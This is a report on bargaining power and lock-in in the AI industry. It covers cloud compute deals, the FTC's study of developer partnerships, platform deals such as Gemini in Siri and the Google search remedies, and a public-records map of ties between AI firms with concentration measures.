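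Custom chips add to this problem if only one cloud company rents them out. When the FTC staff wrote their report, developers could use Trainium only through Amazon and TPUs only through Google. But in December 2025, Broadcom, which helps Google design the TPU, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered racks of TPUs directly from it.

Developers also help design these chips. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, on future versions of Trainium. The more closely a chip suits Claude, the more Anthropic loses by leaving it, but Amazon may also find it harder to rent that chip to anyone else. A participant in one of the partnerships the FTC studied estimated that joint design had given cloud companies better chip performance for the price. At least one cloud company also saw its partnership as a way to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

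Contracts create other kinds of lock-in. An exclusivity clause bars a developer from using another host or selling its models elsewhere. A right of first refusal is milder, since the developer can seek other offers, but its current host can match them and keep the business. Competitors then have less reason to prepare a serious bid, because they will win only if the current host declines to match it.

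A cloud company can also gain bargaining power from a licence to the developer's models and the technology behind them, because it can then keep selling those models after a split. Confidential information also helps, since a cloud company that knows when a developer will run out of compute knows how long the developer can delay a deal.

### What FTC staff found in three partnerships

The FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024, it ordered the five companies to hand over their agreements and explain why they had signed them. It also asked what influence they had over one another, and requested senior managers' documents on exclusivity and competition. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and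 FTC staff added public information up to January 2025.

Staff had to protect trade secrets, so they blacked out many names and figures and attributed most findings to "one CSP" (cloud service provider) or "at least one partnership". Readers usually cannot tell which company agreed to which term. Combining the harshest terms into one contract could be misleading, because they may not all have appeared in the same partnership. Staff collected evidence only from the five partners and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

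The study's clearest example of contractual control is that, in at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current as those it sold directly. It could not launch a model on its own service first or reserve a better version for direct customers. One cloud company's notes show that it also sought equal prices, equal marketing and equal pay for its salespeople.

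At least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment in a developer and the developer's promise to buy compute. But FTC staff found company documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud company listed the spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. A cloud company might also feel safe because it has other uses for the machines. In similar documents, one wrote that if its developer defaulted, it could rent them to others or use them itself. This fallback corresponds to the cloud company's $60 alternative in the bargaining example.

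Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with the right to sell it. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

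The partnerships also gave cloud companies information about developers. At least one saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers for its partner's direct sales, which a supplier would not normally see. One called its partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting the AI infrastructure that developers would need. This information helps a cloud company plan its data centres, but it also helps it compete and bargain with the developer.

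In return, the developers got discounts, some much larger than those cloud companies advertise, and help from their partners' engineers. They also got compute at a time when others could not. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods. A developer without a partner would have had more freedom, but it might not have had any compute to train its models on.

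### OpenAI's move away from a single host

OpenAI had two kinds of exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, which ended at different times. One governed where OpenAI could run its own computing, and the other which cloud companies could sell access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

| Period | OpenAI's own computing | API sales through cloud companies |
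| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 to January 2025 | Microsoft was the exclusive provider | Microsoft only |
| January to October 2025 | Microsoft had a right of first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft only |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Any provider | Microsoft only, with limited exceptions |
| Since April 2026 | Any provider | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI a few days after the FTC staff published their study, keeping only a right of first refusal. OpenAI was then planning Stargate, a data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank, and needed more compute than Microsoft was willing to build for it. Microsoft dropped the right of first refusal nine months later, in October 2025, and could no longer keep OpenAI from using other hosts. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

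OpenAI and Microsoft last made a large change to their agreement in April 2026. The new terms let OpenAI serve all its products through any cloud provider, although new products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by then, so part of the amendment formally permitted a change already under way. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026), Google Cloud was also offering OpenAI's models by October, making them available on all three of the largest US clouds.

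OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap. The payments probably do little to keep OpenAI on Azure, because the published terms do not link them to where OpenAI runs its models. They also no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Malik (2026) notes in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that parts of the earlier agreement depended on whether OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, a milestone the two companies could have disputed at great expense.

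OpenAI bought more from Microsoft after their exclusivity ended. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, two-thirds more than the average quarter in the previous fiscal year. The increase is unsurprising while compute is scarce, but it shows why sales figures are a poor measure of lock-in, since OpenAI's purchases rose even though it had become freer to leave.

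Microsoft has also reduced its dependence on OpenAI. It builds its own frontier models, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) connects this to the freedom to compete that Microsoft gained from its revised agreement with OpenAI. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had begun moving some features in its apps from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own. Microsoft also uses Anthropic's Claude in parts of Copilot.

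When both sides improve their alternatives, neither necessarily gets a better deal. If both alternatives in the bargaining example rose by $8, to $28 and $68, the companies would still receive $30 and $70. But their combined gain from staying together would fall from $20 to $4, so a smaller dispute could separate them. Microsoft and OpenAI may also have less to gain from staying together than before, although the $250 billion commitment and Microsoft's shareholding still give both strong reasons to cooperate.

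### Anthropic's several clouds and chips

Anthropic avoided an exclusive host from early on. Google invested in it and supplied it with compute in 2023, and Amazon became its "primary" cloud provider later that year. In November 2024, Amazon also became its primary training partner. The FTC staff quoted a press report from that month warning that moving to Amazon's Trainium chips could make it harder for Anthropic to use other clouds.

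That has not happened so far. Anthropic now uses Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from two makers, and rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies. The warning was reasonable about the engineering, because every added chip family needs its own software, testing and repairs, but it underestimated Anthropic's growth. If supporting another chip family cost a hypothetical $200 million a year, that would have been about 1% of Anthropic's compute bill at the rate of early 2026, but few startups could afford it. Technical lock-in is therefore probably much stronger for small developers than for the ones the FTC studied.

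Even for Anthropic, serving customers is easier to move between types of chip than training is. A company can answer one customer's request on a TPU and the next customer's on a GPU. A large training run usually needs many thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them, so a developer can't simply spread it over whatever machines are free. Downing reported that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, the most flexible part of its demand.

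Anthropic's finances have improved its bargaining position too. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. It needed investors to pay the difference, and Amazon and Google were two of the largest. A year later, these costs were 55% of revenue. Its Nasdaq listing in November 2026 gave it a source of money other than its suppliers, though it still has some funding ties to them, including Google's conditional $30 billion.

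### Less dependence on each supplier, more obligations overall

Having several suppliers protects a developer if one has an outage, raises its prices or refuses to sell, but not if the developer's sales fall. In the FTC's study, Anthropic's publicly reported spending commitments were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. Its minimum commitments to them are now $110.0 billion and $121.3 billion. OpenAI also took on large new commitments as it added Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon to its hosts.

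These minimums make a choice of hosts less useful. Suppose a developer owes Microsoft $10 billion and Oracle $10 billion for the year, but needs only $15 billion of compute. It can choose where to run its work, but it will pay $20 billion either way. A second host improves the price of future contracts much more than the terms of existing ones.

Another host also helps only if it has machines available. According to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of Anthropic's amended prospectus, SpaceX can give notice on one agreement in January 2027 and on the other in March, so Anthropic could lose both supplies by June. Anthropic expects its longer-term contracts and leases to cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, or $3.8 billion a month. At full delivery, the SpaceX agreements would make up about 45% of the monthly bill when combined with those longer-term commitments. SpaceX's share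 of capacity would probably be lower, because Anthropic pays more for short-term compute.

Much of the capacity that could replace SpaceX's will come later, if at all. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that a party can terminate. Only $4.3 billion of this spending falls before October 2027. SpaceX therefore has considerable leverage over Anthropic in the first half of 2027, even though Anthropic has more suppliers than ever. Using that leverage would cost SpaceX about $37 billion a year unless it found another tenant or used the machines for its own Grok models.

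*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. This may reduce its dependence on cloud companies, but it would still need chips and electricity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that some of its power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic can change chip makers several times in that period, but it will find it harder to leave the sites where it has promised to buy power.

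### Suppliers that need their customers

OpenAI now accounts for about 11% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue. According to Bishop, that is more than Microsoft earns from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs together with Surface devices. Losing that revenue would hurt Microsoft, but the company could probably rent many of the machines OpenAI uses to other customers while compute remains scarce.

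Smaller suppliers have fewer ways to recover. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies must build or buy what it will rent, and Global Data Center Hub argues that they can raise the money because Anthropic has promised to pay. Once a builder has put up a data centre for one tenant, the value of its alternative to that tenant can drop sharply, as in the last row of the bargaining table, and the tenant could then demand a lower rent.

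Minimum payments exist partly to keep a developer from waiting until the building is finished and then renegotiating the deal. But they protect the supplier only as long as the developer can pay. A developer that cannot pay a large bill could gain leverage over its supplier. If OpenAI told Oracle that it could not afford the full price, Oracle might accept less, because Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and could have trouble finding another customer of that size.

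Anthropic is now seeking similar commitments from its own customers. Kahn reports that it offers businesses discounts on Claude if they sign multi-year contracts with non-cancellable minimum payments. By June 2026, it had a backlog of about $10.8 billion, equal to 24% of the $45.8 billion it expects to pay under its own longer-term contracts and leases in the year to September 2027.

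## How consumer platforms gain and give up power through AI deals

Consumer platforms such as the iPhone, Microsoft Office and Reddit have many daily users, which a new AI product lacks. They can use this advantage when they buy a model for their own products, sell an AI developer a prominent place on the platform, or license what their users have written.

| Exchange | Who pays | Who keeps the customer and the usage data | How easily the model can change |
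| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model supply, such as Gemini in Siri | The platform pays the developer | Mostly the platform | The platform can replace it, at the cost of adapting and testing another one |
| Placement, such as the Gemini app on Samsung phones | The developer usually pays the platform | Mostly the developer, once the user opens its product | Users can switch at any time but often don't, and the platform can switch when the contract ends |
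| Content licence, such as Reddit's posts in Google's answers | The developer pays the platform | The developer, if its answers replace visits to the platform | The platform has no say over the model |

The company that keeps the direct relationship with customers can sell them other things and decide which model answers them. It also sees what they ask and where the answers fail. Cen and colleagues describe a common loop in the supply chain in which user data flows back to improve models. A developer that supplies a model without seeing the conversations earns a fee but learns little from users.

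### Gemini inside Siri

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, but neither company has confirmed the price.

Apple presented its new assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June (Dotson, *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini*, 2026). *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) counts five models built from Gemini and notes that Apple left the European Union out. Gemini also runs other features of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI tools. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, distinguishes these models from Google's chatbot of the same name. People who talk to Siri AI are using an Apple product under Apple's terms. In January, Apple and Google said that Apple Intelligence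 would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed to keep users' requests private. Under this arrangement, Apple pays Google without giving it users' conversations.

Evidence from the US search case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari. That is about twenty times Apple's yearly bill for Gemini. The ratio doesn't measure the relative value of a default and a model, because Google earns advertising revenue from searches in Safari and can share it with Apple, and because Apple had other possible model suppliers. It reportedly held talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which wanted several billion dollars a year.

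Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argues that Apple risks giving Google leverage by relying on it too much. Google makes Android, the iPhone's main competitor, and could raise the price or keep its best models for Android phones when Apple's contract comes up for renewal. Apple could do little damage by withholding its payments, since $1 billion is about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue.

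Olson is right about the direction of the risk, but Apple's recent history suggests the risk is small for now. Apple promised a better Siri in June 2024, postponed it the following spring, and still had record iPhone sales at the end of 2025. Customers evidently didn't choose their phones by the quality of the assistant. If they come to rely on Siri AI for everyday tasks, losing the model behind it would hurt Apple much more. Replacing that model would also take time, because Apple would have to adapt new models, some small enough to run on a phone, and test them with all its software.

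Apple's freedom to use other suppliers depends partly on whether the agreement is exclusive, and the companies have not published that term. But Apple kept its existing arrangement with OpenAI. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agrees. Bloomberg reported that neither company paid the other for this. OpenAI got a place on the iPhone under its own name and a direct relationship with anyone who signed in to a ChatGPT account.

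Apple said in January 2026 that the Gemini agreement did not change the ChatGPT integration. But the better Siri AI is, the fewer questions it needs to pass on to ChatGPT. OpenAI could lose most of the value of its place on the iPhone while the contract stays in force.

### Several models inside Copilot

Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, began with only OpenAI's models. In September 2025, Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude to Researcher, a Copilot feature that compiles reports, and to Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build their own assistants. At first, Claude in Copilot ran on Amazon's cloud, so Microsoft was sending some of its customers' work to a competitor's data centres.

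Microsoft keeps the contract with the customer, sends the bill and controls Copilot's access to the customer's documents. It can also change the model used in one feature without changing the others. If Claude writes better reports but an OpenAI model is cheaper for summarising emails, Microsoft can use Claude for reports and the OpenAI model for emails. A developer that raises its price risks being replaced one feature at a time. Microsoft has already begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some apps.

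Microsoft's choice of Claude is also evidence that model quality matters to platforms. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and a large stake in the company. It would have had little reason to pay Anthropic too if it thought customers would never notice a difference between the models.

Using several suppliers creates extra work for Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft has to test each model in each feature, and at first a customer's IT administrator had to switch Claude on, because using it meant that another company would process the customer's data. Microsoft's relationship with its customers also doesn't stop its suppliers from selling to them directly. Anthropic sells its own Claude add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint, so a business can use Claude in the same spreadsheet whether it buys it from Microsoft as part of Copilot or from Anthropic.

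### What the US search case decided about AI products

A platform that sells placement can lose some of its freedom. According to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), Google's payments to Apple began as a share of advertising revenue in return for making Google the only default search engine in Safari. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 for the option to choose another default and still receive a share, but Google refused both times. The payments also gave Apple less reason to build its own search engine. By 2021, Google was paying browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all its other search costs combined.

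In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used these exclusive contracts to maintain illegal monopolies in search and search advertising. Chatbots had become a threat to search engines by the time he considered remedies, and he did not want Google to repeat the strategy with Gemini. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he issued on 5 December 2025, therefore applies to AI products as well as search. Google may still pay for placement in the United States, under these conditions:

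- A contract that pays a partner to distribute Gemini must end within one year.
- Google cannot withhold its app store, or any other app, from a phone maker that declines Gemini.
- Google cannot pay a phone maker or carrier to refuse a competitor's AI product.
- A payment for placing Gemini on one device cannot depend on placing Search, Chrome or Gemini anywhere else.
- Apple must remain free to promote other search engines and AI products, and Google cannot make payment for one default, such as search in Safari, depend on another, such as Gemini in Siri.

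The restrictions cover AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, but not AI features in products such as Gmail and Google Photos. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, the judgment lasts six years.

Google had asked for looser rules for Gemini that would let it offer Maps or YouTube only to partners that also took Gemini. It argued that it had no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft distributed Copilot in a similar way. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta replied that nobody had given evidence that Microsoft did this. He added that the remedies were meant to let others compete, not to keep Google level with its competitors.

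Google also proposed multi-year contracts that partners could leave annually without a fee. Mehta chose a fixed end date instead because Google's earlier contracts had been hard to leave and had attracted no meaningful rebidding. When a contract expires, the partner must negotiate again anyway and can easily ask OpenAI or Microsoft for an offer, without first having to decide to leave. Google's contract to put Gemini on Samsung phones began in January 2025 and, according to testimony in the case, was to run for at least two years. Under Mehta's ruling, Google could not sign a new contract of that length.

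Even with an annual contest, the same company may win every year. Mehta acknowledged that partners would tend to stay with Google because it could pay more. He still refused to ban payments, since a ban might hurt the phone makers and browser companies that depend on the money. He also thought AI developers had more money to bid with than older search engines did. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

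Mehta wrote these rules for deals in which Google pays to put its product in front of users, so they don't clearly fit the Siri agreement, in which Apple pays for Gemini and Siri AI carries Apple's name. The one-year limit could cover any agreement that requires a partner to use a Google AI product, but a model that Apple builds into Siri may not count as Google's product. If it doesn't, Apple and Google can keep a multi-year contract for the model, but any payment to make the Gemini app a default has to end after a year.

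Both sides have appealed. Google wants the DC Circuit appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling, and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. It also objects to sharing its search data with competitors and to counting AI companies as competitors. If the court overturned the ruling, the limits on Gemini contracts would presumably end too.

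The US Department of Justice is appealing only Mehta's refusal to ban payments, not his decision to let Google keep its Chrome browser. Part of its argument is that AI products threaten Google's dominance now, and Google could use its monopoly profits to stop them before a court reconsiders the ban. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. The court had not set a date by 21 October.

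### Reddit's licences

Reddit sells developers access to its users' discussions, which are useful for training models and for answering questions about products, hobbies and personal problems. Google signed a licence in early 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year. OpenAI followed in May 2024 with a licence that press estimates put at about $70 million a year, but neither company has confirmed the amount.

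The companies have not published the expiry dates either. According to Reddit's 2024 prospectus, the licences it signed that January were worth $203 million in total and ran for two to three years. If Google's was among them and had the longest term, it would end in early 2027. *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (Qué!, 2026) reported in July that Reddit was debating whether to renew, which would fit that date. OpenAI's licence would end in spring 2027 if it also ran for three years, but that is a guess based on the terms of other contracts.

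Reddit might give up $60 million a year from Google because Google can use Reddit's discussions to answer questions on its own results page. Readers then have no need to visit Reddit, where they would see advertisements. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* describes ending the licence as a way to stop this.

The licence is worth keeping if the fee is larger than the advertising revenue that Reddit would recover by ending it. The $60 million fee is roughly 3% of the about $2.1 billion that Reddit earned from advertising in 2025. Losing 3% of visits would probably cost Reddit less than $60 million, because people who arrive from a search, read one page and leave see fewer advertisements than regular users do. But Reddit would also lose some future regular users, since many people first find the site through Google.

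Ending the licence may not bring the visits back, though, because Google could answer the same questions from other websites. Reddit could keep new discussions out of search results on Google by blocking Google's search crawler, the software that collects pages for its search engine, but Reddit would also lose the visits it still gets from ordinary links. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 and the AI search company Perplexity that October, accusing both of getting its content without a licence. These lawsuits partly protect the price of Reddit's licences, because a licence is worth much less to a developer that can get the same discussions free.

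Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Reddit was seeking a compromise in which its fees would rise as its content became more important to AI answers, and Google would do more to help turn searchers into regular Reddit users. Such terms would account for the customers Reddit loses as well as the content it sells. Reddit's bargaining position is fairly strong for a website, because licences provide only a small part of its income. The Stochastic Parrot's *If Reddit Is the Gas of the AI Industry* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, gives a figure of $43.3 million for one recent quarter, or about $173 million a year, though this probably includes some sales other than licences. A publisher that relied on licence fees for half its revenue would find it much harder to refuse a renewal, even if it knew it was losing readers.

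### Does distribution matter more than the model?

If distribution mattered more than model quality, Google should have the most popular AI assistant. It controls Android, Chrome and the leading search engine, while OpenAI had to attract most of its users to a new app and website.

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, most of them presumably on ChatGPT. Alphabet said a month later that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. The gap is larger than the two numbers suggest, because a monthly count includes people who use an app only once. If 40 of every 100 monthly Gemini users opened the app every week, and the other 60 opened it once, spread evenly over four weeks, 55 would use it in any given week. Gemini would then have about 550 million weekly users, less than half of OpenAI's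 total.

Gemini is not clearly catching up with ChatGPT. Its monthly users rose by 54% in a year, from 650 million to about 1 billion. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by almost half over about the same period, from just over 800 million in October 2025. Some of Gemini's growth also came from better products. A popular image generator helped raise its monthly users from 450 million to 650 million in the summer and autumn of 2025, while Google's control of Android and Chrome hardly changed.

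Copilot is even stronger evidence against the claim. Microsoft puts it in Windows and Office, and in 2025 it ran mostly on models from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. That October, Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users across all its Copilot products. Copilot had similar models to ChatGPT and far better distribution, yet fewer than a fifth as many users, even comparing its monthly count with ChatGPT's weekly one. Neither model quality nor distribution can explain that gap. ChatGPT's early start, familiar name and design probably matter more.

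Defaults have a much stronger effect in search. Microsoft's Bing handles 6% of US searches, but about 80% of those in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. People who type a question into the address bar usually accept the default search engine. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, benefit from the same habit. They had more than 2 billion monthly users by mid-2025, few of whom had set out to use an AI product. Distribution therefore seems to matter more when AI is part of something people already do than when they look for an assistant by name.

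Siri AI belongs to the first group because iPhone owners don't need to install it. Its success would be good for Gemini as a model but would not show up in Alphabet's user count, which covers only the Gemini app. It could lower that count if iPhone owners who now use the Gemini app switched to Siri.

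## Mapping the network from public records

Nobody keeps a central record of which AI companies supply, fund or own one another, so researchers have to assemble one from public documents. Cen and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, released such a map in November 2026.

The mapping began with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Mistral and Baidu. For each provider and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, a program searched Google for the provider's name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". It also searched TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. A language model then read each page twice and listed every pair of organisations with a tie. For each pair, it gave a short description, a supporting excerpt, and the tie's type, direction and status (proposed, established or ended).

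The searches produced more than 13,000 documents. After merging different names for the same organisation, the researchers had about 9,700 organisations. They then removed individual people, ended deals, links that were only competition, public comments, and organisations that appeared in fewer than three records. They also merged reports of the same link within a calendar month. This left 37,472 links among 4,520 actors, mostly companies but also governments and universities.

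To test the language model, the researchers compared 50 random records with their sources. They could not check four of them, for example because the page had disappeared. Of the other 46, 45 had the correct article title, both names, type of tie and status. The remaining record listed an investment in the start-up Rork as proposed, although the article described a completed funding round. With such a small sample, the true accuracy rate could be as low as about 89%. The researchers did not check the direction of the ties, which several rankings depend on, and the test could not reveal links that the searches had missed.

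Missing links are probably the bigger problem. All 15 companies with the most links were among the 36 search terms. The program searched for Google twice, as DeepMind and as Google AI, and the researchers later merged the results. TSMC, ASML, Oracle and CoreWeave were not search terms, so they appear only when a page about another company mentions them. Snowflake, a data-software company that was a search term, ranks eighth, ahead of all four.

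### Five rankings with four leaders

The table shows who leads on five measures. The middle column counts most kinds of established ties, including investments and partnerships, while the last column counts only supply ties.

| Measure | What raises a firm's score | Leader, most ties | Leader, supply only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of links | Having many ties | Google (1,345) | Google (426) |
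| Betweenness | Lying on the shortest routes between other firms | Google (0.163) | Google (0.072) |
| PageRank | Receiving links from firms that score highly themselves | OpenAI (0.051) | OpenAI (0.033) |
| Two-step reach | Having many direct customers, and customers of those customers | Nvidia (1,817) | Google (1,019) |
| SpringRank | Supplying others more than they supply it | – | TSMC (1.60) |

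PageRank, originally a way to rank web pages, scores each firm by how often someone would arrive there by following arrows from one firm to the next, with occasional random jumps. Supply arrows point from seller to buyer, and investment arrows point from investor to company. OpenAI leads largely because many important firms supply and fund it. On supply links alone, Nvidia scores slightly below Snowflake, so PageRank is a poor guide to which firms control scarce inputs.

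Nvidia's lead in two-step reach is also fragile. When only supply links are counted, Google reaches 1,019 firms, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017, so a few missing articles could change the order. Supply links alone are also a safer guide to direction than the broader count, whose arrows don't all mean the same thing. A supply arrow runs from the supplier to the firm that depends on it, but if the language model labelled a tie "one-sided dependency", the arrow runs from the dependent firm to the one it depends on. SK Group points to Nvidia, for example, because its chip company uses Nvidia's software in its factories.

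SpringRank comes from *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks* (2017). It treats every link as a spring that tries to hold the supplier one level above its customer. If firm i supplies firm j, and their levels are sᵢ and sⱼ, the strain on the spring is

½(sᵢ − sⱼ − 1)²

SpringRank chooses the levels that minimize the total strain. If A supplies B and B supplies C, levels of 2, 1 and 0 remove all strain. If C also supplied A, the total strain would be lowest with all three on the same level. The method can therefore rank firms even when the network contains loops.

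TSMC, the AI-chip company Groq, and the compute-rental companies Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN score highest on this measure, while buyers such as Uber and the US government score lowest. This ranking is much closer to what most people mean by a supply chain. But Crusoe and IREN score above Nvidia even though they buy its chips, probably because the searches found many of their customers and few of their suppliers. ASML should rank above TSMC, which buys its machines, but it is not among the top six. It may have had fewer than the 50 links required for the ranking.

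### A supplier with one link

None of these measures includes replaceability, the main test of dependence between two firms. A small invented network shows how much that matters.

A lens maker sells to a chip factory. The factory sells to two cloud companies, and each cloud company serves two developers. A consulting firm advises both cloud companies and all four developers. Users spend $25 with each developer, or $100 in total. Nobody else can make the lenses or the chips, and the cloud companies need new chips to keep running. Other consultants are easy to find. Each cloud company has room for one extra developer, and users would not switch developers.

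| Firm | Links | Two-step reach | SpringRank | Users' spending lost if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lens maker | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | $100 |
| Chip factory | 3 | 6 | 1.75 | $100 |
| Consulting firm | 6 | 6 | 1.25 | $0 |
| Each cloud | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | $25 |
| Each developer | 2 | 0 | 0 | $25 |

The lens maker has the fewest links, and its betweenness is zero because no route between two other firms passes through it. Yet all $100 of spending depends on it. Losing the consulting firm would cause only brief disruption, even though it has the most links.

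SpringRank ranks the lens maker first only because of its position in the network. If a second lens maker started selling to the factory, both would score 2.75. If each could meet all of the factory's demand, either one could then fail without users losing anything.

Link counts can also understate dependency in the real data. Among semiconductor links, Nvidia has 238, AMD 69, Intel 55 and TSMC 52. TSMC manufactures chips for both Nvidia and AMD, which would find it far harder to replace than its rank behind Intel suggests.

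Cen and colleagues also look for chokepoints by sorting the network into communities, groups of firms with many ties to one another, and counting each firm's links to other communities. OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank fall into one community, and Anthropic, Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir into another. In compute, Nvidia has 165 links to other communities, while TSMC has 27, one fewer than OpenAI. This method identifies firms that connect different parts of the industry, but not which firms others can't replace.

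### How concentrated is the industry?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. A market with one seller scores 1, and one with ten equal sellers scores 0.1. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If one firm has 70% of a market and three others have 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about two.

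Cen and colleagues calculate an index of 0.020 for the whole company network, equivalent to 51 equal firms. For compute and hardware the index is 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal firms, although that part of the network contains 740 companies. The index is 0.036 for models, 0.026 for data and 0.012 for investment.

These figures are based on each firm's share of documented relationships, not of sales, so a small pilot project counts as much as a $300 billion contract. Each relationship also involves two firms, so no firm can hold more than half of the total, and a monopolist that supplied everyone else would score only a little over 0.25. The researchers expect that revenue-based shares would show more concentration.

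Other data support them. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company disclosures and analysts' figures. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google held about 25% of AI compute at the end of 2025. The square of that share alone is 0.0625, more than the study's figure for all compute and hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle a combined 71%. Even if the other four split their 46% equally, the index would be at least 0.115.

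The same method gives a minimum index for cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). If the three companies had equal shares, the index would be about 0.15, and unequal shares would raise it.

| What the shares measure | HHI |
| --- | --- |
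| Documented links in compute and hardware | 0.054 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | At least 0.115 |
| Spending on cloud infrastructure, second quarter of 2026 | At least 0.15 |
| AI compute by designer of the chip | Above 0.25 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 1 |

The fourth figure follows from Epoch AI's finding that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, since the square of any share above half is above 0.25. The fifth follows from ASML being the only supplier. All five figures describe the hardware side of one industry, and the one based on the number of documented links is by far the lowest.

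Whether concentration is rising also depends on the measure. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, partly because the most-linked tenth of firms now holds a larger share of relationships. But they also report that 1 divided by the index has trended upward, so the index itself has fallen. Both can be true if many firms with few links joined the network while the very largest lost some of their share. The trend is clearer in ownership of compute, where the five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

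### Gaps in the public record

Most contract terms are secret, and the network leaves out even the published ones. A record's description may mention a price, but links have no dollar values. The link between Nvidia and OpenAI therefore stayed the same when Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion gave way to a $30 billion investment. Press figures for that investment also varied, from roughly $20 billion to $100 billion across the 31 documents Cen and colleagues found from February 2026 alone.

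The dataset can also include outdated deals, because each record gives a deal's status when the article appeared and later news does not change it. The researchers' diagram of OpenAI's customers includes one link that describes Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology. Another describes OpenAI serving its models on Google Cloud, which became possible only after that exclusivity ended. Users could keep only recent records, but they would then lose long contracts that reporters covered once, at signing.

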